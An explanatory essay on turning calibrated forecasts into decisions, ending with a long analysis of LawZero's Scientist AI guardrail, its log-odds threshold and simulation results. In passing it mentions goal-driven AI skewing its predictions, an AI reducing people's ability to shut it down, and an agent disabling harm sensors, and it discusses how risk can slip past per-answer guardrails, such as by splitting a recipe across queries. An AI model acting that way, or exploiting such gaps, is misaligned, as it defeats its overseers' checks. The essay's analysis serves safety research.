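# Decision rules that turn calibrated predictions into action

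## What a decision rule adds to a probability

A decision rule is a procedure, written or unwritten, that turns a prediction into an action. People need one whenever the forecast is a probability and the choice is yes or no. Given a 10% chance of frost tonight, a fruit grower might pay to protect the crop while the manager of a road-gritting crew leaves the trucks in the depot. Both can be right, because the cost of protection as a share of the loss it prevents differs between them. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper by David Richardson from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), collects estimates of this share, which were 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists and 0.125 for winter road gritting. To minimize average cost, each should protect when the probability is above their own share (derived below), and 10% is above the grower's share but below the gritting manager's.

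The probability of frost was the same for both people, but it did not determine what either should do. That also depended on how much each outcome mattered to the person choosing and, where a loss could ruin somebody, on how much risk that person was willing to take. In the frost example, it is clear who makes these judgments, but it is less obvious when an AI system makes the forecast and another program uses it. Some AI safety researchers want to build systems that only predict and have no preference about what happens as a result, because they expect such systems to be safer than systems that pursue goals. If an AI supplies only the probabilities, somebody else has to decide how much each outcome matters and how much risk to accept, which leaves open who will do this and how carefully.

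### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when the predicted probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 20% of the events given a 20% probability happen. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses a slightly broader definition, in which predictions are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. A hundred predictions of 0.6 add up to 60, so about 60 of the events should happen, but calibration doesn't determine which ones.

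Calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose it rains on 20 of 100 days. A forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated without observing anything about the weather that day. A second forecaster announces 80% on 20 days, 16 of which turn out wet, and 5% on the other 80, 4 of which turn out wet. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows formally that a predictor that ignores its observations and always returns the overall frequency (the base rate) is calibrated but completely uninformative. Statisticians call the quality it lacks sharpness or refinement. Bolder forecasts are harder to keep calibrated, so there is some trade-off between the two qualities.

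Every calibrated probability also depends on how someone chose to define the event. For rain, somebody has to decide how much water counts and over what area, and Höltgen notes that such definitions depend on value judgements.

### Utility and the threshold

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it is, so that outcomes can be traded off against one another. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability. The textbook rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility.

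For a yes-or-no choice about one uncertain event, that rule boils down to a single cut-off. Call the probability of the event $p$. If the event happens, having acted is better than not having acted by some amount $B$, the benefit of acting rightly. If the event does not happen, having acted is worse by some amount $C$, the cost of acting needlessly. Acting is the better bet when the first amount, weighted by its chance, is larger than the second:

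$$pB > (1-p)C$$

Multiply out the right-hand side to get $pB > C - pC$, move the $pC$ across to get $p(B + C) > C$, and divide:

$$p > p^* = \frac{C}{B+C}$$

With $C = 1$ and $B = 19$, the threshold $p^*$ is 1/20, or 5%. At a forecast of exactly 5%, the expected gain from acting equals the expected loss (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1 = 0.95), so it makes no difference whether one acts. At 10%, the expected gain is about twice the expected loss. Multiplying $B$ and $C$ by the same number doesn't change the threshold, so someone still has to supply their ratio, but that requires much less information than a full list of utilities.

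Richardson's version is equivalent, though it is written differently. In his model, the user pays $C$ for protection whether or not frost comes, and loses $L$ if frost comes and the crop is unprotected. The benefit of protecting when frost comes is then $L - C$, and the formula reduces to $C/L$, the share quoted for orchardists and gritters. Richardson traces the model to work by Ångström in 1922.

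Medical researchers derived the formula separately. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. They also derived a lower threshold, at which a test becomes worth its risks. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where $H$ is the harm of treating a healthy person. This is $C/(B+C)$ with $H$ in place of $C$. They then add a multiplier for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment relative to the disease. Suppose the threshold would be 5% for a patient who minds a major bleed as much as a blood clot. In their formula, it becomes 10% for a patient who minds the bleed twice as much, even though the drug, the trial data and the probability of disease are the same.

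Many guidelines sort patients who have had a clot by their five-year risk of another, with more than 30% counting as high, 15% as intermediate and 3% or less as low. Djulbegovic and colleagues also report that they could not tell how these thresholds were calculated.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how someone weighs the two errors. Anyone who acts at a threshold of 5% is behaving as if missing the event were 19 times as bad as acting for nothing. At 25% the ratio is 3 to 1, and at 50% the two errors count the same. The ratio is implied even if nobody chose it deliberately, so calculating it is a useful way to check a threshold that came without an explanation. Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2020) asked participants at a live science event for the probabilities at which they would act. People were generally willing to leave a campsite at lower probabilities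 than they needed in order to go to the beach, which makes sense because the campsite question involved dangerous winds and the beach question risked only a wasted trip. Presenting the experiment again, Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2021) point out that a threshold reveals a person's cost-loss ratio if the person is choosing optimally. But a low threshold can also come from distrust of the forecaster, habit, or a default that nobody changed.

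A forecaster who issues a plain yes-or-no forecast in effect picks one threshold for every user. Richardson calculated how much of a perfect forecast's value different users would get from ECMWF's single best-guess forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than a millimetre of rain in a day. Users whose cost was about 0.3 of their loss got up to 40% of that value. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing and would have done as well with climate averages. When each user instead applied their own threshold to ECMWF's probability forecasts, all of them did better than with the yes-or-no forecasts, and many more got some benefit. All the real ratios he lists are 0.125 or lower, so most real users were probably among those who got nothing from the single forecast.

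This is the best argument for keeping the threshold out of the predictor. It assumes that each user knows and applies their own cost-loss ratio, but Richardson concedes that little is known about real users' costs and losses.

### What calibration guarantees, and what it leaves open

In Höltgen's umbrella example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 1, getting caught in the rain without one means a loss of 3, and the other two combinations involve no loss. So $C = 1$, $B = 3$ and the threshold is 25%. Höltgen proves that if the forecasts are calibrated at every value the forecaster uses, a person following any threshold rule can calculate their total utility over those days exactly, in advance, by adding up the predicted utilities. A threshold of 25% therefore does at least as well as any other on those days. The proof requires only a finite list of forecasts and a finite list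 of outcomes, and doesn't assume that "true" probabilities exist.

Suppose this person relies on the first of the two earlier forecasters, who announces 20% every day. That is below the 25% threshold, so the person never carries the umbrella and gets soaked on all 20 rainy days, for a total loss of 60. The second forecaster announces 80% on 20 days. The person carries the umbrella on those days, needlessly on 4 of them, and gets soaked on 4 of the other 80, for a total loss of 4 + 12 = 16. Both forecasters are calibrated, and both totals match what their forecasts implied beforehand, but the person loses nearly four times as much with the first.

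A third forecaster sorts the days as well as the second but announces 30% on the 80 mostly dry ones, so the person carries an umbrella every day and incurs a total loss of 80, having expected 60. This is worse than following the forecaster who never looked out of the window. All of these totals are illustrative and use Höltgen's loss values. Calibration therefore matters a good deal to anyone who acts on a threshold. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) states the general result as a guarantee of no regrets, meaning that a person who treats calibrated predictions as if they were the best possible ones will do at least as well, on average, as by responding to them in any other way.

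Simeone stresses that the guarantee holds on average over all cases and need not hold for a particular case. It also applies only to comparisons with other rules that use the same predictions and no other information.

The guarantee also assumes that the stakes are the same every time. In Höltgen's umbrella example, the losses are the same every day, and he says that the analysis becomes more complex if they vary with the wind or the day of the week. Suppose rain causes a loss of 3 on an ordinary day and 300 on the day of an outdoor wedding. A forecaster whose 5% days are wet 5% of the time could be badly wrong about the weddings, and if there are few of them, the overall calibration record would not show it. The person needs forecasts that are calibrated on wedding days taken separately. If every day is treated as its own special case, only perfect forecasts meet this requirement. This is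 a problem for using AI predictions to prevent rare and severe harm, because there are few cases where the stakes jump, and so little record on which to check the predictions.

Even with constant stakes, a forecasting record covers only the past. Höltgen gives a bound on how misleading a sample can be, provided that it is a fair draw from the cases that matter. If the true average error is 0.2, at most about a tenth of samples of 200 forecasts will show an error below 0.05, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 will. That is reassuring when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but for a rule with a 5% threshold, an undetected error of 0.05 is as large as the threshold.

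*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) treats full calibration as intractable and shows that a weaker property, decision calibration, is enough for taking the forecast at face value to be the best worst-case policy. One predictor can be decision-calibrated for many decision-makers at once, but someone has to specify in advance which decisions it will serve. For forecasts with still weaker guarantees, the paper derives a more defensive rule. In tests with a small neural network on two datasets, this rule did better than taking the forecast at face value when conditions changed after training, and only slightly worse when they didn't.

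### Attitudes to risk

So far the rule has been to maximise an average. Plenty of sensible people do something else, and insurance is the everyday case.

In an illustrative example, a person has 160 and faces a 5% chance of losing 150 of it. Insurance against the loss costs 10. With insurance, the person ends up with 150 for certain. Without it, they have a 95% chance of keeping 160 and a 5% chance of being left with 10. A person who cares only about expected money declines the insurance, because the average loss is 7.5 and the premium is 10. A person whose utility is the square root of wealth, so that each extra unit of money matters less than the one before, buys it because their expected utility is 12.25 with insurance and 12.17 without. A person who wants the worst possible result to be as good as possible also buys it, because the worst result is 150 with insurance and 10 without.

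All three believe the same calibrated 5%. Their disagreement shows up as different thresholds for the chance of loss at which insurance becomes worth buying:

| What the person maximises | Buys insurance when the chance of loss is above | At a forecast of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected money | 6.7% | Declines |
| Expected square root of wealth | 4.2% | Buys |
| Money, with extra weight on bad outcomes | 3.4% | Buys |
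| The worst possible outcome | 0% | Buys |

The row on extra weight comes from a different idea, due to the philosopher Lara Buchak. Under square-root utility, losing 150 matters more when it is nearly all the money you have. Buchak claims that a person may also reasonably care about the spread of outcomes, even after settling how good each one is. Her theory starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, scaled by a function of its probability. If the function is squaring, a 95% chance gets a weight of 0.9025. With money taken at face value, going uninsured is then worth 10 + 0.9025 × 150, or about 145. That is less than 150, so this person also insures. Defenders of expected utility object that someone who weighs outcomes this way will sometimes turn down free information.

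The distinction changes what a designer has to do. Curved utility only alters the sizes of $B$ and $C$, so the formula still applies, but Buchak's weighting changes the formula itself. A team that carefully asks people how bad each outcome would be, then computes $C/(B+C)$, has ruled out the attitude to risk that Buchak describes without discussing it.

A third kind of caution is about the probability itself. A person may be willing to judge by average money and still not trust the 5%. Simeone describes the standard treatment, which is to take all the probabilities that are plausible given the data (a "credal set") and choose the action whose average result is best under the least favourable of them. He gives a formula for how wide the set must be to contain the truth with a chosen confidence. In the insurance case, at 95% confidence, 1,000 past cases leave a margin of about 4.7 percentage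 points. The chance of loss could then be as high as 9.7% and the average loss as high as 14.5, so the person should buy. With 10,000 cases the margin shrinks to 1.5 points and the average loss is at most 9.7, so the same person should decline. Enough data removes this kind of caution, but it doesn't change the square root or Buchak's weighting, because those describe what people care about.

People often confuse these, and the label "risk-averse" adds to the confusion. One popular rule maximises value-at-risk, the result a person can count on getting, at a minimum, with a stated probability. At 90%, the rule recommends against insurance in the example above, because going uninsured leaves the person with 160 in 95% of cases and the other 5% don't affect the calculation. At 99%, it recommends buying. Simeone points out that value-at-risk limits how often bad outcomes occur but not how bad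 they are. He suggests using conditional value-at-risk, which averages over the worst cases. Going uninsured yields an average of 85 over the worst tenth of cases, so this rule recommends buying insurance.

The worst-case rule has the opposite defect. Höltgen observes that it means carrying an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above zero. A person who follows it has no use for a calibrated forecast, since 0.1% and 50% lead to the same action. An AI system that never assigns a probability of exactly zero would always take the precaution under this rule.

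### AI systems without goals

A goal-free AI is meant to estimate probabilities very well and deliberately omit everything a decision rule adds to them. The best-developed design is the Scientist AI of LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Oliver Richardson and colleagues start from decision theory's usual picture of an agent, which has beliefs and preferences and chooses actions that serve its preferences given its beliefs. They want an AI that has the beliefs without the preferences. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Bengio, compares the result to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

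Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the danger in advanced AI comes from goals that nobody specified. Training on human writing may teach a system to imitate human drives, and training on human approval rewards it for the effects its answers have on people. A system with goals may then skew its predictions to bring about outcomes it prefers. The paper proposes a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language and is never rewarded in training for what its answers cause. It can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but if the design works, it has no preference among them.

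The predictor should approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from its data and starting assumptions. This target differs slightly from calibration as defined above. Bengio and colleagues accept that these probabilities can be mistaken when the data are thin or the assumptions poor, so one still has to check whether they match real frequencies.

An example from Fornasiere and colleagues shows how easily a preference can get into a predictor. An ordinary classifier, trained to fit the data, has no goal in their sense, but a classifier whose designers count one class double does have a preference. Doubling the weight on "harmful" raises a true probability of one in three to a reported 50%. A program that blocks anything at 50% or above will then block at a true risk of 33%, although the threshold written in the program is still 50%. Keeping utilities out of the predictor makes it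 possible for people to inspect them. Whether people do inspect them, and whether this separation makes the whole system safer, is disputed.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes a program outside the predictor, called a scaffold, that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. Before any consequential step goes ahead, the predictor estimates benefits, harms and uncertainty. In the paper's example, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of a serious outage at 2%. If the operator of a photo-sharing site thinks an outage is 30 times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold for holding the patch back is a 1/31 chance of an outage, about 3%, so the patch goes in. A hospital that puts the ratio at 99 has a threshold of 1% and should wait. The predictor is designed so that it cannot determine which ratio is right.

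Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guardrail, the code that blocks an output when the predicted harm is too high, takes its thresholds and its definition of harm from outside the predictor. They call defining harm a normative decision that humans should make. Whether designers have identified the right harm is an "important and very difficult normative question" that they leave unresolved.

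## What the Scientist AI guardrail leaves people to set

LawZero's guardrail is a decision rule, which Bengio and colleagues write in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* as a formula with a single threshold and no costs or benefits. The people who run the guardrail have to settle several questions before it can block anything. They settle one more, perhaps without noticing, when they adopt the formula's unit.

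### The release rule

A user submits a statement, and the predictor returns the probability that it is true. Before passing this number on, the scaffold asks the predictor how likely the harm event is if the user receives the number, and how likely it is if the user receives nothing. The harm event is an outcome that the designers described in advance and that either happens or doesn't.

The guardrail compares the two probabilities in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 10% chance means odds of 1/9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Write $p_1$ for the chance of harm if the scaffold releases the answer and $p_0$ for the chance if it withholds the answer. The increase is then

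$$\Delta = \max\left(0,\ \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)$$

If $\Delta$ is at or above a threshold $\alpha$, the scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of the number. An answer that makes harm less likely has a $\Delta$ of zero, the same as one that has no effect on harm. The definition allows $\alpha$ to be zero, but the guardrail would then withhold every answer, because a $\Delta$ of zero would meet the threshold.

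In a toy example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters the claim that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause an event the designers have marked as harmful. LawZero calls the 30% risk "clearly much too high", and the scaffold returns noprediction.

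Most people would agree with the verdict, but they can't check it against the formula because the example doesn't give the chance of harm if the user gets no answer. If that chance is 1%, answering raises the log-odds of harm by about 3.7, which is a large increase. If the user already has most of the recipe and the chance is 29% without an answer, answering raises the log-odds by only 0.05. With $\alpha$ set to 1 for illustration, the guardrail would withhold the answer only if the chance of harm without it was about 14% or lower. LawZero seems to say "clearly" because of the 30% itself, but the rule uses only the increase in log-odds.

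To run the rule, people have to supply four things:

- the harm event
- the threshold $\alpha$, which limits how much any single answer may raise the log-odds of harm
- a limit called $A_{\text{safe}}$ on how much the whole deployment may raise them, compared with a system that never answers
- a default, meaning what happens when the guardrail withholds an answer or blocks an action.

They may also have to choose between forecasts, because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. If a bank's customers read that there is a 90% chance of a run on the bank, they may rush to withdraw their money and make the forecast correct. A published 5% might keep them calm and also turn out correct. The scaffold looks for a number that would still be the predictor's estimate once people had seen it. Where several numbers qualify, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose among them by "explicit,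 audited criteria", such as preferring the lower predicted chance of the harm event. In the bank example, the scaffold would announce 5% because announcing it leads to the better outcome. Most people would probably want that, but whoever writes the criteria is then deciding what happens to the bank.

### Describing the harm

Designers can describe the harm event in ordinary language. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, the AI system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. In another, a single actor has gained economic, computational or political resources "beyond a specified threshold". Their example for a mental-health chatbot is severe harm to N users who were healthy at the start.

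Someone has to set the threshold and N, the number of severely ill users at which the harm event occurs. If N is 100, the event does not occur when 99 users become severely ill, and 10,000 cases count the same as 100. Unlike a utility function, a true-or-false event does not give more weight to a larger disaster. A designer who wants the guardrail to be stricter about larger disasters would need to define a separate event for them, with its own threshold.

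Words like "meaningfully" are vague, but the design partly protects against this because the predictor can spread its probability over several readings of the description. Any reading under which the answer would be dangerous raises the estimated chance of harm. Suppose the predictor gives equal weight to two readings, and an answer has a 4% chance of causing harm under the stricter one and none under the looser one. The estimate is 2%, which may be enough to block the answer if the chance of harm without it is close to zero. So the guardrail becomes more likely to block an answer when the designers' meaning is unclear, although this doesn't settle what they should have meant. Fornasiere and colleagues call human values "notoriously difficult to specify", and add that people revise them and don't all share them. Bengio and colleagues think an imperfect description is good enough for the guardrail,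 which is open to dispute.

### What a threshold in log-odds implies

When $\alpha = 1$, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the chance of the harm event from 1 in a million to 3 in a million, because the log-odds rise by 1.10. It releases an answer that raises the chance from 10% to 20%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.81. If a million answers of each kind were released in separate cases, the first kind would lead to about 2 extra harm events and the second to about 100,000.

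This happens because log-odds measure proportional change when an event is rare, which can be useful for catastrophes that are very unlikely to begin with. Suppose an answer raises the probability of a pandemic from one in a million to one in a thousand. A rule that allowed any increase of less than one percentage point would let this answer through, but the log-odds rise by 6.9, far above the threshold. The log-odds rule works much less well for harms that are already common, such as a vulnerable person's mental health getting worse.

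The implied trade-off makes the problem easier to see. Suppose that withholding a useful answer costs 1 unit. A person who maximises expected utility would withhold the answer when the added probability of harm, multiplied by how bad the harm is, comes to more than 1. Working backwards from $\alpha = 1$ gives the badness that would justify the threshold at each starting point:

| Chance of harm without the answer | Guardrail withholds if the answer raises it to | Increase in probability | Implied badness of the harm, if a lost answer costs 1 |
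|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 1.7 in a million | about 580,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.17 points | about 580 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 points | about 60 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 points | about 8 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points | about 4 |

A designer who uses $\alpha = 1$ everywhere acts as if the same harm were 580,000 times as bad as a lost answer in one setting and 8 times as bad in another. It's hard to think of a reason to want this. The designer could choose a different $\alpha$ for each setting, but would then have to estimate how bad each error is, which a single threshold seemed to make unnecessary.

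The table also gives every answer the same value, and the rule has no way to vary it. If one answer would help a laboratory finish a vaccine, another would settle a bet, and both would raise the log-odds of harm by 1.2, the guardrail withholds both. In the earlier software patch example, the operator compared the harm of an outage with the harm of a needless delay, but this formula has no term for the harm of a delay. A designer can compensate by raising $\alpha$ where answers tend to be valuable, but $\alpha$ then includes an unstated estimate of their average value.

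Bengio and colleagues also want designers to set $\alpha$ conservatively, to allow for errors in the predictor's estimates. An auditor who finds that $\alpha$ is 0.5 cannot tell whether the designers thought the harm was very bad, thought the answers were not worth much, or didn't trust the predictor. The right correction depends on which of these it was. For example, a better predictor would be a reason to raise $\alpha$ only if distrust of the old one had kept it low. Recording the margin for error separately would be more informative.

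### Small increases add up

A guardrail that checks each answer separately can let many small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose a system releases 100 answers and each raises the log-odds of the harm event by 0.1. That is a tenth of the illustrative threshold, so the guardrail withholds none of them. If the increases add, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The probability of harm would rise from 1 in a million to about 2.2%.

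Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this by making it a separate assumption that a perfect predictor behind the guardrail would keep the total increase within $A_{\text{safe}}$. They say that people must check or assume this for each harm event and each deployment. Whoever builds a real system must also establish how the increases from single answers combine. *G-CARB* (2026) similarly proves that when AI agents act in steps, harm per step can stay below a limit in every run while the share of runs that end in harm exceeds it.

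The total increase in risk may differ from the sum of the individual increases. It would be much smaller if a user asked the same question 100 times, because the user would learn little after the first reply. It would be larger if two halves of a recipe were harmless alone but dangerous together, as they might be. A guardrail can detect this second case only if it has a record of earlier questions, which is optional in Bengio and colleagues' definition. Even with the record, the guardrail measures each new increase from a starting point that earlier answers have already raised. After 50 of the answers described above, the chance of harm has risen from 1 in a million to about 150 in a million, and the next answer only has to be acceptable compared with that higher figure.

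For a deployment of limited length, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing $A_{\text{safe}}$ among the answers, either as a fixed allowance for each or as a budget that the system uses up. If $A_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 and the system gives 100 answers, the fixed allowance is 0.01 per answer, about a 1% proportional increase in the odds. To apply it, the predictor would have to distinguish a harm probability of 1.00 in a million from 1.01 in a million. No forecasting record could show whether it can do this. A service that gives a million answers would need an allowance 10,000 times smaller.

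A running budget avoids wasting allowance on harmless questions, but whether a user gets an answer would then depend on how many risky questions other people had already asked. Starting a new budget with each conversation would be fairer to users, but someone with bad intentions could get a new budget by opening another conversation. Bengio and colleagues leave these alternatives to future work.

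### What the safety theorem covers

The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, and the definition of "dangerous" also uses $A_{\text{safe}}$. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm event by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that never answers.

The limit on the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is the product of two numbers. If a huge number of predictors were created at random, before any training, and sorted into groups by how closely their answers match the ideal ones, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous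 predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof from these definitions takes only a few lines. The theorem assumes that training does not multiply the dangerous share beyond some finite limit. The result is reassuring only if both that share and the limit are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove. They argue that serious harm would take many wrong safety judgements that all fit together, and that training doesn't reward a predictor for producing that pattern. In the chatbot example, they imagine 100 critical moments for each of 100 users and suppose that 1% of predictors would make the dangerous error at any one of them. If the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the share could be far larger, because a predictor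 that misunderstood one common sign of distress could make the same mistake thousands of times.

In practice, designers can't calculate either number directly, so they can't derive $A_{\text{safe}}$ from the theorem. Lowering it holds the system to a stricter standard, but it also makes more predictors count as dangerous, which can weaken the guarantee. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off but don't try to resolve it.

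The theorem also doesn't protect against a badly chosen $\alpha$. If the threshold lets through too many small increases, even a perfect predictor meets the definition of dangerous, and better training would then bring the system closer to a deployment that exceeds the limit. The paper also measures harm by the probabilities that the data support, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count against the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) notes that the argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger systems that act in the world and use the predictor as a component.

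### When withholding is the risky choice

All of this compares releasing an answer with withholding it. Bengio and colleagues say they are assuming that withholding is the cautious option because nothing happens afterwards. Where abstention is itself risky, they write, "the appropriate threshold requires separate analysis".

The formula solves part of the problem. If silence makes the harm event more likely than an answer would, the increase from answering is zero, and the guardrail releases the answer at any threshold above zero. A problem remains when silence and speech cause different harms and the harm event includes only one of them. Suppose a nurse asks whether a certain dose of a drug is lethal. If the harm event is that someone deliberately poisons another person, it excludes a patient who dies from the wrong dose because the nurse received no answer. If the event is that someone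 dies of poisoning, it includes both deaths. The designers' wording therefore determines whether the guardrail takes the patient into account, even though they may never have considered such a case.

A safe default is even harder to find when the guardrail checks actions. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new server may do more damage than one that finishes the job. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues call for a conservative default action or policy, and people would have to design one for each kind of work.

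LawZero expects the Scientist AI to monitor other AI systems and block actions that might cause harm. Canada and Germany are backing LawZero with C$300 million, which will pay for more researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. If the project succeeds, stopping an agent partway through a task could become routine, and people will need to have decided beforehand what the agent should do next.

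### A more cautious estimate of harm

The guardrail described so far uses a single probability of harm, averaged over all the explanations that the predictor finds plausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) made an earlier, more cautious proposal in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of harm would understate the risk if the correct member is in an alarmed minority, so it is safer for the committee to adopt the highest estimate, which is never below the true risk. But some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the committee needs a way to leave out the far-fetched ones.

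Here is an illustrative case. An AI agent proposes to delete a folder. There is a 60% chance that the folder holds temporary files, a 30% chance that it holds old backups and a 10% chance that it holds live customer records. The chance that deleting it causes serious harm is 1% for temporary files, 2% for backups and 50% for customer records. The average is

$$0.6 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 6.2\%$$

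One of the cautious rules multiplies each theory's plausibility by its estimate of harm. It picks the theory with the largest product, which is the one about customer records, and then uses that theory's full estimate of 50%. If the guardrail blocks anything above a 10% chance of harm, it would let the agent delete the folder when using the average but not when using the cautious estimate.

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. They assume that the observations are independent draws from a process that doesn't change, and that the correct theory is among those considered. They don't specify how much data is enough.

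The paper gives another rule for data that can change over time, as happens when an agent learns and acts differently. The rule ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps each theory whose plausibility is at least a chosen fraction of the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it, then takes the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept. The paper calls this fraction $\alpha$, but it is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the release rule, so "plausibility cut-off" is a clearer name.

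In the folder example, the running total at the customer-records theory is 100%, so the rule keeps this theory only if the plausibility cut-off is 0.1 or lower. With a cut-off of 0.2, the rule drops it and the highest remaining estimate is 2%. This is below the average of 6.2%, so at that cut-off the rule is less cautious than plain averaging, even though it was designed to be cautious.

People choose the confidence level at which this rule's guarantee holds. For 95% confidence, the plausibility cut-off must be below 5% of the weight the correct theory had before any data came in. Nobody knows which theory is correct, so people have to guess that weight. Both cautious rules reflect the distrust of probabilities discussed earlier. Someone who trusts the 60%, 30% and 10%, and wants the best result on average, should use 6.2%.

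Averaging is a poor choice in at least one case, even with plenty of data. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when sensors record harm. As long as the sensors work, both theories predict the same observations, so no amount of data can show which one describes the harm people care about. They disagree about an action that would disable the sensors. An average scales down the warning by the weight of the theory that gives it, while a cautious rule with a low enough plausibility cut-off keeps both theories and acts on the higher estimate of harm. If the designers count tampering as harm, the guardrail then has a chance to stop the first attempt to disable the sensors.

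### Testing the rules on an exploding bandit

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio and colleagues compared these rules in a simulation simple enough to do the Bayesian calculations exactly, so errors in approximating the probabilities could not affect the results.

The simulation is a version of the "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms and receives a reward. Each arm has ten features, each either active or inactive. An arm's average reward is the number of its active features that are on a single hidden list, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, updates its beliefs after every reward, and tends to choose the arms with the highest expected reward.

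If a single reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set this limit at about the best arm's expected reward, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. They wanted to imitate situations in which something the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The episode also ends after 25 choices or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

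The experiment tested four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with varying harm cut-offs. Each guardrail rejected an arm if its estimated chance of an explosion was above the cut-off. One guardrail averaged over the possible lists, and two used the cautious rules described above. The last used the true list, which was hidden from the others, and so had the true probability of an explosion for every arm.

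The cheating guardrail made no prediction errors, but its safety still depended on the harm cut-off that the researchers chose. With a low enough cut-off, it kept explosions near zero, but at 10% they were frequent. As the paper explains, if every choice carried exactly a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 choices would be about 93%. To keep the risk for the whole episode at 10%, the limit on each choice would have to be about 0.4%.

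The averaging guardrail had no explosions at low harm cut-offs and frequent ones at higher cut-offs. It generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

The rule with a plausibility cut-off performed very differently depending on where the researchers set that cut-off. Near zero, the rule kept many theories and used the worst estimate among them, so it rejected almost every arm. The agent had few explosions but earned very little reward, and raising the harm cut-off hardly helped because the estimates of harm were so inflated. Near one, the rule kept little more than the most plausible theory and rarely rejected anything, so explosions were frequent. The agent earned more by taking these risks, but with a harm cut-off of 10%, explosions began to end episodes so early that rewards fell. In the middle of the range, the rule performed much like plain averaging, sometimes a little better and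 sometimes a little worse.

The rule that picks the largest product was about as conservative as a very low plausibility cut-off. The rule's proof doesn't apply to this simulation because the agent's choices change as it learns and different lists can produce identical rewards.

These results make the formal guarantee less attractive than it sounds. Each list starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires a plausibility cut-off below about 1 in 20,000. At a cut-off that low, the guardrail would presumably reject nearly everything. The less extreme settings, at which the agent could earn a reasonable amount, have little or no guarantee.

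The simulation shows a trade-off between safety and usefulness in the guardrail, and better predictions don't remove it. Someone has to decide how many explosions are acceptable for a given amount of reward, even if LawZero's claim that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" in its design is true of the predictor.

The researchers also ran another 10,000 episodes, with arms chosen at random and no rejections or explosions, to check how often the estimates from the rule with a plausibility cut-off were at least as high as the true risk. At high plausibility cut-offs, the estimates were high enough much more often than the theory guaranteed. But for choices with a true 50% chance of an explosion, the estimates at those cut-offs were usually too low. The good overall record came from less dangerous choices. This is the same problem as in the outdoor wedding example, so anyone who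 sets a guardrail's threshold should check its record on dangerous cases separately.

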